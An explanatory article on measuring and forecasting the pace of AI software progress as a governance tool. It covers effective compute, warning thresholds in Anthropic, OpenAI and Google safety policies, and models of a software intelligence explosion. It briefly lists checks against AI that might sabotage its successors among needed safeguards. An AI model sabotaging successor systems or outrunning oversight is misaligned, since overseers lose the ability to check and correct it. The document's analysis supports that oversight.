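# Measuring and Forecasting the Pace of AI Software Progress as a Tool of Governance

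## What is AI software progress, and why monitor its pace?

AI software progress is improvement in artificial intelligence that comes from anything other than more computing power: better algorithms, data and training methods, better ways of prompting a finished model or connecting it to tools, and cheaper ways of running it. The other source of improvement is compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train, test or run their models. Compute leaves traces in chip orders, buildings and power lines, but software progress happens mostly out of sight inside a few companies. Its pace became a pressing question in 2026, as those companies handed more of their research to AI. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that one basic measure of OpenAI's models had improved about seven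 times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

### How developers build a model

A model such as GPT or Claude starts as a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts new text. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that this simple process creates.

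The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. The developer then equips the finished model with instructions, tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding, a program that calls the model repeatedly so that it can work through a long task.

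More compute helps at every stage because it allows a larger network, more text and more practice attempts. Developers can also improve the software at every stage by filtering the text, changing the network's design, writing better practice tasks or improving the scaffolding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, so the gain is not all due to software. GPT-5 is a clearer example of software progress because OpenAI trained it with less total compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Edelman and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI explained in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI did this by concentrating on the later training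 of a smaller model.

### Compute efficiency and effective compute

Researchers usually measure software progress in terms of compute. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI asks the reader to picture a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. For a given set of methods, capability rises with compute, so the line slopes upward. A better method shifts the line to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the gain in compute efficiency. If last year's methods needed 300 units of compute to reach a result and this year's need 100, compute efficiency has tripled.

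Effective compute combines the two sources in one number:

effective compute = compute efficiency × training compute

Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. Suppose, for illustration, that compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. Adding the percentage increases, 300% and 200%, would wrongly suggest a sixfold rise. Growth rates do add when they are expressed as logarithms, which is how most charts of AI progress show them. In powers of ten, compute contributes 0.60 a year and efficiency 0.48, for a total of 1.08, and ten to the power 1.08 is 12. Software therefore accounts for 44% of the progress in this example. Ho's own best guess for efficiency growth is nearer tenfold a year, with a very wide margin of error.

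The same arithmetic shows why a claim that "progress has doubled" is uninformative unless it specifies software progress or overall progress. If software progress runs twice as fast while compute grows as before, two years of efficiency gains fit into one, so efficiency grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year and effective compute grows 36-fold. In powers of ten, the growth in effective compute rises from 1.08 to 1.56 a year. Software progress has accelerated by a factor of 2, but overall progress by a factor of only 1.44. Someone who watches only overall progress will therefore underestimate how much software progress has sped up.

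Effective compute oversimplifies software progress in some respects. In its simplest form, it assumes that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but some methods save far more in large training runs than in small ones. It also doesn't account well for distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model looks very efficient because the measure leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without making a higher level possible.

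Software progress can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, which measures of training leave out. In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson gave the example of an AI that can do the work of human researchers. If each copy took a tenth of the compute to run, the same chips could run 300 million copies instead of 30 million, even if each copy were no more capable than before. Software progress is therefore broader than growth in training compute efficiency, and the usual measures capture only part of it.

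### Why outsiders cannot see it

Outsiders can study AI hardware, even across borders, because chips come from a small number of manufacturers and a large data centre needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and what it reveals about China's shortage of compute. A better training recipe leaves no comparable physical trace, since it may consist of some code, a cleaner dataset and the knowledge of which experiments failed.

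Companies also have good commercial reasons to hide it, because the numbers a regulator could use to judge how fast a developer is moving are often useful to its rivals. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

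Compute is also hard to measure from outside a company. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but not how it divides them between training runs, experiments and customers. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of those released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations, some far less (reported in Chinese in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Outsiders who overestimate compute will attribute to hardware some gains that came from software, and so will underestimate software progress.

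Looking only at released models also distorts the apparent pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are added to the chart.

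### Why automated research would speed up software in particular

Software research requires thought and experiments, and AI can supply the thought directly, whereas adding compute requires factories, money and years of construction. Davidson illustrated the potential scale with a toy calculation. In it, a future model can do all the intellectual work of an AI researcher, and training it takes 3 × 10^27 operations over four months. The chips that trained it therefore perform about 3 × 10^20 operations a second. If one step of the model's thinking takes 7 × 10^12 operations, the same chips can run about 40 million steps a second. If the model needs a thousand steps to match one second of a good researcher's work, the chips can do the work of about 40,000 researchers working nonstop, at a company that employs hundreds.

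Much of the work of improving a finished model, such as prompting and scaffolding, needs little besides ideas, so it would gain most from a large supply of cheap labour. Pretraining is harder to speed up because new methods often require a new training run, which takes months, and researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that use scarce chips. Davidson thought the need for experiments was the best objection to his own argument. He replied that abundant labour could design them better, catch bugs beforehand, stop failed runs early and learn more from small trials. He also argued that a developer with a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency could give up a factor of three to train for one month instead of three.

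The historical evidence weighs somewhat against this reply. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. A commenter on Davidson's transcript made a similar point, noting that academia and the open-source community have far more contributors than the leading companies but have achieved much less, presumably because they lack chips. The comparison is loose, since the leading companies also have private knowledge and their pick of the talent. Davidson stressed that nobody knows which side is right, because there is hardly any precedent for one input to a science growing explosively while the others stay fixed. Since the possibility is serious and reasoning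 alone cannot settle it, the pace of software progress is worth measuring.

### What monitoring is for

Software progress raises a distinctive concern among the reasons to worry about AI, which is that it can intensify races between rival developers. Compute slows a race in two ways, according to Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note by Davidson. Developers have to wait for new chips and new investment, and each can roughly observe how much compute the others have, which lets it rule out that one of them is racing far ahead. Fast software progress removes both the delay and the reassurance. A cautious company that cannot tell whether its competitor has just found a hundredfold gain has a reason to hurry, even if the competitor has found nothing. Credible measurements could calm that fear, but only if the competitors get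 to see them, and the measurements might instead confirm it.

Faster progress also makes safety testing harder. A test result describes a model at one moment, with the tools and methods of that moment. If a company tests every six months and the pace of progress doubles, what used to be a year of progress now happens between tests. Davidson adds that a company short of time to explore a new model is more likely to miss dangers for which it has no test. Replacing tests that are no longer useful also takes effort. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to test.

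Oversight of AI companies does not speed up when AI progress does. A legislature still needs months or years to pass a law, and an employee still needs time to discover that a company has broken its own safety policy, decide what to do and speak up. Software progress also weakens rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. If efficiency triples each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about a ninth as many in two years. A regulator who counts only chips would miss these gains in compute efficiency, which a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called a very large component of the acceleration in AI research.

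AI companies have the data to monitor this progress, and some do, but their own assessments have needed correction, which is a reason not to leave monitoring to them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not the evidence for it, and objected that the report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI automates research completely. In its review of the next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

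### The proposal and its three tasks

The idea of treating measurement as a safeguard in its own right goes back to Davidson's 2023 talk. The slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, list the protections a company should have in place before AI greatly speeds up its research. These include outside oversight, security against theft by states, checks on AI that might sabotage its successors, and "comprehensive measurements and forecasts of the pace of software progress". The Forethought note of March 2025 repeats the phrase, but it describes itself as rough and places better measurement among the measures that feel "somewhat lower priority" to its author.

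Measurement is more important in the note than that ranking suggests, because companies would also use it to decide when to pause. Davidson wanted them to measure their software progress every two months, starting immediately, and to pause if the pace doubled and the other protections were missing. Forecasts matter because the danger may grow after the pace has doubled. He also wanted companies to forecast how fast they could progress if they put everything into capabilities, or trained a model with ten times the compute. These forecasts would help a regulator decide what safety standards to demand before a developer gets access to that much compute.

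A monitor has to establish how fast AI is progressing, what is causing the progress and where it is heading. METR's assessment of Anthropic, as Mowshowitz summarises it, covers all three. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Compute and software both contribute to capabilities, so this estimate alone does not show how fast software is improving.

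METR judged that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. The cause matters because a burst of progress from AI doing research can speed up further research, while one from a lucky discovery or a large purchase of chips may fade. Davidson suggested using controlled trials and staff surveys to distinguish these causes, and measuring over a long enough period that a fluke doesn't cause a false alarm.

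The direction is the hardest to establish because past measurements cannot determine it. METR had access to Anthropic's internal forecasts for a future model, and reported no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

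## How fast is dangerously fast, and how much warning would there be?

A measurement can serve as a warning only if someone has decided beforehand how fast is too fast. In the March 2025 Forethought note, Davidson set the threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2023. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance used to halve every 12 months, it would now halve every four, falling eightfold in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without more training compute, but considers it scarier because the AI would already be extremely capable at the start. He estimates that a threefold speed-up would probably require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of the tasks in AI research.

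Davidson wants companies to act before that point, so he proposed two warning signs. The first is three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In the same example, training requirements would halve three times in those 18 months, an eightfold reduction, compared with 2.8-fold at the old pace. The period is long to guard against a lucky streak, so if AI is very probably the cause, Davidson would accept a year's worth of progress in six months.

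The other sign is AI that can do many AI research tasks on its own. It covers cases where the pace jumps so suddenly that little time passes between a doubling and a tripling. Davidson suggests a test of, say, ten research tasks. The test only has to rule out a large speed-up, not estimate its size, so it must be very implausible that an AI could fail it and still triple the pace. This is hard to ensure, because an AI that can't finish a research project alone may still save researchers a lot of time.

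### The thresholds in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a safety policy that sets a threshold for automated research, but the thresholds measure different things. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, the company can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become capable of replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" its overall capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, with the automation of research as a plausible and substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold in April 2026, after readers questioned the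 wording. Because expectations count, the company can meet the threshold before the acceleration happens. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic warned that it might soon do so, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI recognises it either by a superhuman research agent or by AI producing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*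 (2026) announced in August that the framework would change. The company was still using its categories in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the loosest wording. A model reaches the first level for research once Google has used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't specify a speed-up factor or a number of years. A model reaches a higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels, in case a model reaches a level before the next scheduled assessment.

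| Threshold | What must speed up | Compared with | Factor | Does an expected speed-up count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, first warning sign | Software progress | 2020–23 | 2, over 18 months | No |
| Forethought, danger line | Software progress | 2020–23 | 3 | Yes, if AI could cause it |
| Anthropic | Overall capabilities | Expected rate, and fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 2 | Yes |
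| OpenAI, Critical | Time per model generation | 2024 | 5, for several months | No, but a superhuman research agent does |
| Google, acceleration level | AI progress | "Historical rates" | None stated | No |

The factors in the table are not directly comparable, because Davidson's refer to software alone and the companies' refer to progress as a whole. In Anthropic's own example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years' growth at the old pace (3 × 3 × 3), so software progress must be three times as fast. On these numbers Anthropic's threshold is the same as Davidson's danger line, and at his first warning sign overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as before.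 Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires software progress to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure would be right if software had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress instead of half.

The same conversion puts OpenAI's threshold much higher. If software supplied half of the progress in 2024 and compute keeps growing as it did then, a fivefold overall speed-up requires software to improve nine times as fast. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the threshold was met. That is right if "several months" means about seven, but OpenAI hasn't specified the number. The critique also points out that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, so nobody could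 tell exactly when one had taken a fifth of the usual time. The other criterion for Critical might be met earlier, but it depends on a judgement that an AI researcher is superhuman.

### How the baseline can change the verdict

Whether the pace of progress has passed Davidson's first warning sign can depend on the baseline. Suppose a company's software efficiency doubled once a year from 2020 to 2023, doubled 1.6 times a year in 2024 and 2025, and doubled 2.4 times a year in 2026. The 2026 pace is 2.4 times the 2020–2023 pace, which is past the warning sign if it lasts for 18 months, but only 1.5 times the 2024–2025 pace, which is not.

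Anthropic's baseline also depends on the company's judgement of how much AI contributed to its past research. If it decides that AI contributed little in 2024 and 2025, the faster pace of those years becomes the baseline and is harder to double. If it decides that AI was already contributing significantly, those years are excluded and the baseline is lower. The requirement of three model generations at least prevents a brief burst of progress from setting the baseline.

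A baseline that moves forward each year would be worse. If the pace rises by half every year, a comparison with the previous year always gives 1.5 and never reaches 2, even though the pace more than triples in three years. Google's phrase "historical rates" would allow such a comparison. A fixed early baseline avoids this problem but gets harder to use as it ages. Developers now improve their models in ways that barely existed in 2020, and good models now get similar scores on tests from that time. METR's inside assessment of Anthropic used a baseline that began only in 2024, so its finding of a doubling doesn't show how the pace compares with 2020–23.

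### When AI research feeds on itself

The first warning sign is useful only if enough time passes between a doubling and a tripling of the pace. That time depends on how strongly progress accelerates itself. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth modelled two opposing effects. Better AI does more and better research, which improves AI further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more computing hardware, can happen only if the first effect outweighs the second.

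A single number, r, expresses the balance. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort to date. "Software" here means the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run, with gains in their ability converted into an equivalent number of extra copies. If S is the level of software and K is cumulative research input, then, in suitable units:

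S = K^r

Once AI does all the research and compute is fixed, the amount of new research each month is proportional to the number of AI researchers, and so to S:

dK/dt ∝ S

The growth rate of software is r times the growth rate of K, which is S divided by K. Since K equals S^(1/r), this gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S / K = S / S^(1/r) = S^(1 − 1/r)

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 2, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of S, so it doubles when software improves fourfold. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and software grows at a constant rate. If r is one half, the exponent is −1 and the growth rate halves each time software doubles.

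Eth and Davidson concluded from past data that r is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates a median of 1.2. It starts from 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision. It doubles this because efficiency gains can also buy more capable models, and raises it again, to 4, to account for improvements made after pretraining. It then lowers the figure to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because good ideas will be scarcer by 2030. Several of these steps are guesses, and the paper's range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both strong acceleration and rapid slowing.

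### From the warning to the danger line

The formula gives an illustrative warning period. Measure the pace as a multiple of the baseline, and let D be the time software took to double at that baseline. The time from twice the pace to three times is then:

(1/2 − 1/3) × D / ((1 − 1/r) × ln 2)

If D is 12 months, the result is about 17 months for r = 1.2 and 6 months for r = 2.

These figures assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. In practice they duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips. The later Forethought paper accounts for this with p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the labour suddenly doubles. Its median is 0.3, so twice the labour makes progress only 23% faster. The exponent in the growth formula becomes p(1 − 1/r), which makes the warning period 3.3 times as long. But the paper also assumes that software,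 in its broad sense, has recently doubled every three months, which makes the warning period a quarter as long, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

Davidson's 18-month measuring period uses up some of this time, because an average over the past 18 months lags behind the current pace when progress is accelerating. The last column of the table shows how much time is left when that average reaches double the baseline.

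| Baseline doubling time | p | r | From 2 to 3 times the pace | Time left when the 18-month average reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 1.2 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 | 6 months | None: pace already 3.5 |
| 12 months | 0.3 | 1.2 | 58 months | 49 months |
| 12 months | 0.3 | 2 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 1.2 | 14 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 2 | 5 months | None: pace already 4.0 |

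So if the feedback is strong, the 18-month sign can come too late even when the acceleration is smooth. The six-month version would give more warning, about three months with a yearly doubling, p = 1 and r = 2.

All of these figures are based on a constant r and on AI already doing all the research. In the full Forethought model, r falls as software approaches its physical limits, so at r = 1.2 the pace may level off before it rises from 2 to 3 times the old pace. The assumption of full automation is a bigger problem, because at twice the old pace humans would probably still be doing part of the work. Their involvement would weaken the feedback, but AI would also be taking over more of the work each month, which adds acceleration that the formula leaves out. The true warning period could therefore be longer or shorter than the table shows.

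### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's main estimates cover the period after full automation, which the paper defines as the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The paper assumes that nobody slows the work down to understand it or check its safety. The model samples thousands of combinations of values for r, p, the initial jump in speed and the distance to the limits of software, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

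| Progress, at the recent overall rate | Within 1 year | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These are years of overall progress, from compute and software together, but the model holds compute fixed. It also assumes software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress. Continued growth in compute would add further progress. The paper warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

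Much of the speed comes from the initial jump, which the model estimates at 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–24, with a median of 8. A survey of five AI researchers gave an estimate of about 10, or 28 when they estimated the sources of speed-up separately. A simple economic model gave 15. The paper's median is lower because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements by then.

A jump to 8 times the old pace would pass both of Davidson's markers, so the amount of warning depends largely on whether research is automated gradually or all at once. If automation takes several years, the pace will spend some time between 2 and 3 times the old rate. If one new model completes it, only the test of research tasks could give warning. The median case would also fall just short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, even though AI would be doing all the research. With compute still growing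 at its old rate, software progress at 8 times the old pace makes overall progress 4.5 times as fast.

### Whether scarce compute would keep the acceleration small

Sceptics reply that the need for experiments would prevent all of this. If a company had 900 times as much research labour but the same number of chips, each researcher would have almost no computing power for experiments. The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than tenfold, whereas Forethought expects several further tenfold gains.

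The dispute is largely about how well research labour can substitute for experiments. Forethought's model assumes it substitutes well, so doubling labour always raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, however scarce compute becomes. Suppose instead that labour and compute matter equally at the start but substitute poorly, so that total research input is their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute), with both starting at 1. Even unlimited labour would then only double the input, and so at most double the pace of progress. The pace would never reach Davidson's danger line unless compute also grew or experiments needed less of it.

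Eth and Davidson rely on that last possibility. In the past, better algorithms have let the same chips handle more and more experiments and training runs. The later paper adds that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grow with the supply of chips, so companies have not been able to do more of these experiments, yet progress has continued. Improvements to finished models also need fewer large experiments.

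The paper also cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their work by 40%. Forethought's median assumptions give a slowdown of 68%, so the researchers' guess implies that compute matters less than Forethought assumes. But they were guessing about losing some chips, not about sharing the existing ones among hundreds of times more researchers. The Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate suggests that compute matters more than the researchers guessed.

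The answer matters because r is so close to 1. Forethought's median values correspond to research in which labour and compute each have a weight of 0.5. If labour's weight were below about 0.42, with the other values unchanged, r would fall below 1, and the pace would decline after the initial jump. No existing data can distinguish 0.42 from 0.5. The pace could still be dangerous even under the sceptics' limit. In the simplest version of the model, with r = 1.2 and p = 1, a tenfold improvement in software raises the pace from 2 to 2.9 times the baseline.

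## How is software progress separated from growth in compute?

The warning periods and the conversions between software and overall progress depend on how fast compute efficiency grows. Researchers estimate this by working out how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same performance.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, separated software progress from growth in compute by experiment. They trained later designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

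Even this simple experiment involved judgement. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Small changes to the training schedules of later models often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The rate of progress also depended on the task. Efficiency in image classification improved about 1.7-fold a year, but OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reported that the Transformer, a new design, matched a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less compute, a gain of 3.9-fold a year.

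### Reading a halving time off a scaling law

Outsiders lack the chips, and usually the recipes, to retrain large language models in this way, so they fit an equation to the results of existing models instead. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) developed this approach for image classifiers and found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

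For language models, the starting point is a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss L from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens, or text fragments, in the training data. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the fit supplies the other constants. To add software progress, researchers multiply N and D by efficiency terms that grow over time t:

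effective N = N × e^(g_N × t)  and  effective D = D × e^(g_D × t)

With these in the equation, a later model reaches the same loss with fewer real parameters and tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Two years later, another developer reaches the same loss with 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens, or 1.9 × 10^21 operations. Parameters and data have each become 2.5 times as efficient in two years, so the annual growth rates g_N and g_D are both ln 2.5 / 2, or 0.46. The compute needed to reach that loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) = 0.69 / 0.92 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. Over the two years it fell by a factor of 6.25, equivalent to a factor of 2.5 each year.

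Comparing a single pair of models can give a very misleading estimate of software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow more than 200 million-fold (5^12) a year. A useful estimate needs many models released over many years.

### The 2024 estimate for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. It compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). The ten best versions together gave a similar median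 of 7.8 months but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to growth of between 1.6-fold and 256-fold a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on this estimate, using a 2024 range of two- to sixfold a year. But the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, and Ho and colleagues (2024) found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also had trouble separating the effects of software and compute, because better methods and bigger training runs tended to arrive together.

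This kind of fit can supply a historical baseline, but it is poorly suited to early warning because it can't show whether the pace changed last year. The team checked for acceleration by letting the rate of progress change once, at a cutoff year between 2016 and 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference, and the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

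Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score C that combines results from 38 benchmarks. They related it to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. To separate the two, the team estimated k within families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

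The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family gives a gain of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold, and the 95% intervals for the three families run from 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models at once gives only 2.7- to 3.5-fold, because this method attributes some of the gains from better software to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold. A direct search for models that used less compute within narrow bands of capability gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold.

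Other estimates vary just as widely. Aaron Scher estimated in 2025 that the gain was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, according to a list that Anson Ho compiled for Epoch AI. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates all assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than expected from their separate effects.

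The large exception was the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that all the improvements together gave a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and from a better rule for balancing model size against data.

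Because some software gains depend on scale, the usual estimates overstate what software could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that keeps the same modern design and trains it with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a standard Transformer. A monitor using the LSTM as a reference would therefore report rapid software progress at a company that had only enlarged its training runs, and might mistake a burst of spending on chips for an acceleration in software progress. Small experiments can understate progress because they miss gains that appear only in large runs.

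The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach 2023 levels. Ho also points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. The past may also be a poor guide to research on fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs.

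### Better data

Better data may have contributed more to software progress than new model recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. In training runs of 10^19 operations, the newest dataset cut the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold product of the separate reductions.

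These figures are probably too low for the leading companies, because the training runs were tiny, the tests were easy and the recipes were public. The share due to data may also be too high, because bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model has enough to learn from almost any useful text.

Better data is part of software progress, so it doesn't bias the total by itself, but it affects estimates based on benchmark scores and those based on loss differently. If developers choose training data that resembles the benchmarks, benchmark-based estimates go up without an equal gain in general ability. Loss-based estimates may be too low, because data that makes a model better at mathematics or coding may do little to improve its predictions of old Wikipedia articles.

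The source of the gains also affects how fast they could continue. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. But Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could easily test many such improvements, so automation might speed them up a lot. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explained most of the earlier gains, but also saw signs that new algorithms were starting to contribute more, partly through reinforcement learning.

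### Distillation, reinforcement learning and hidden compute

Distillation can raise estimates of software progress a lot. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, which looks like an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. When Ho and colleagues (2025) put distilled models back into their data, however, their estimate fell slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the supposedly ordinary models may have been distilled too.

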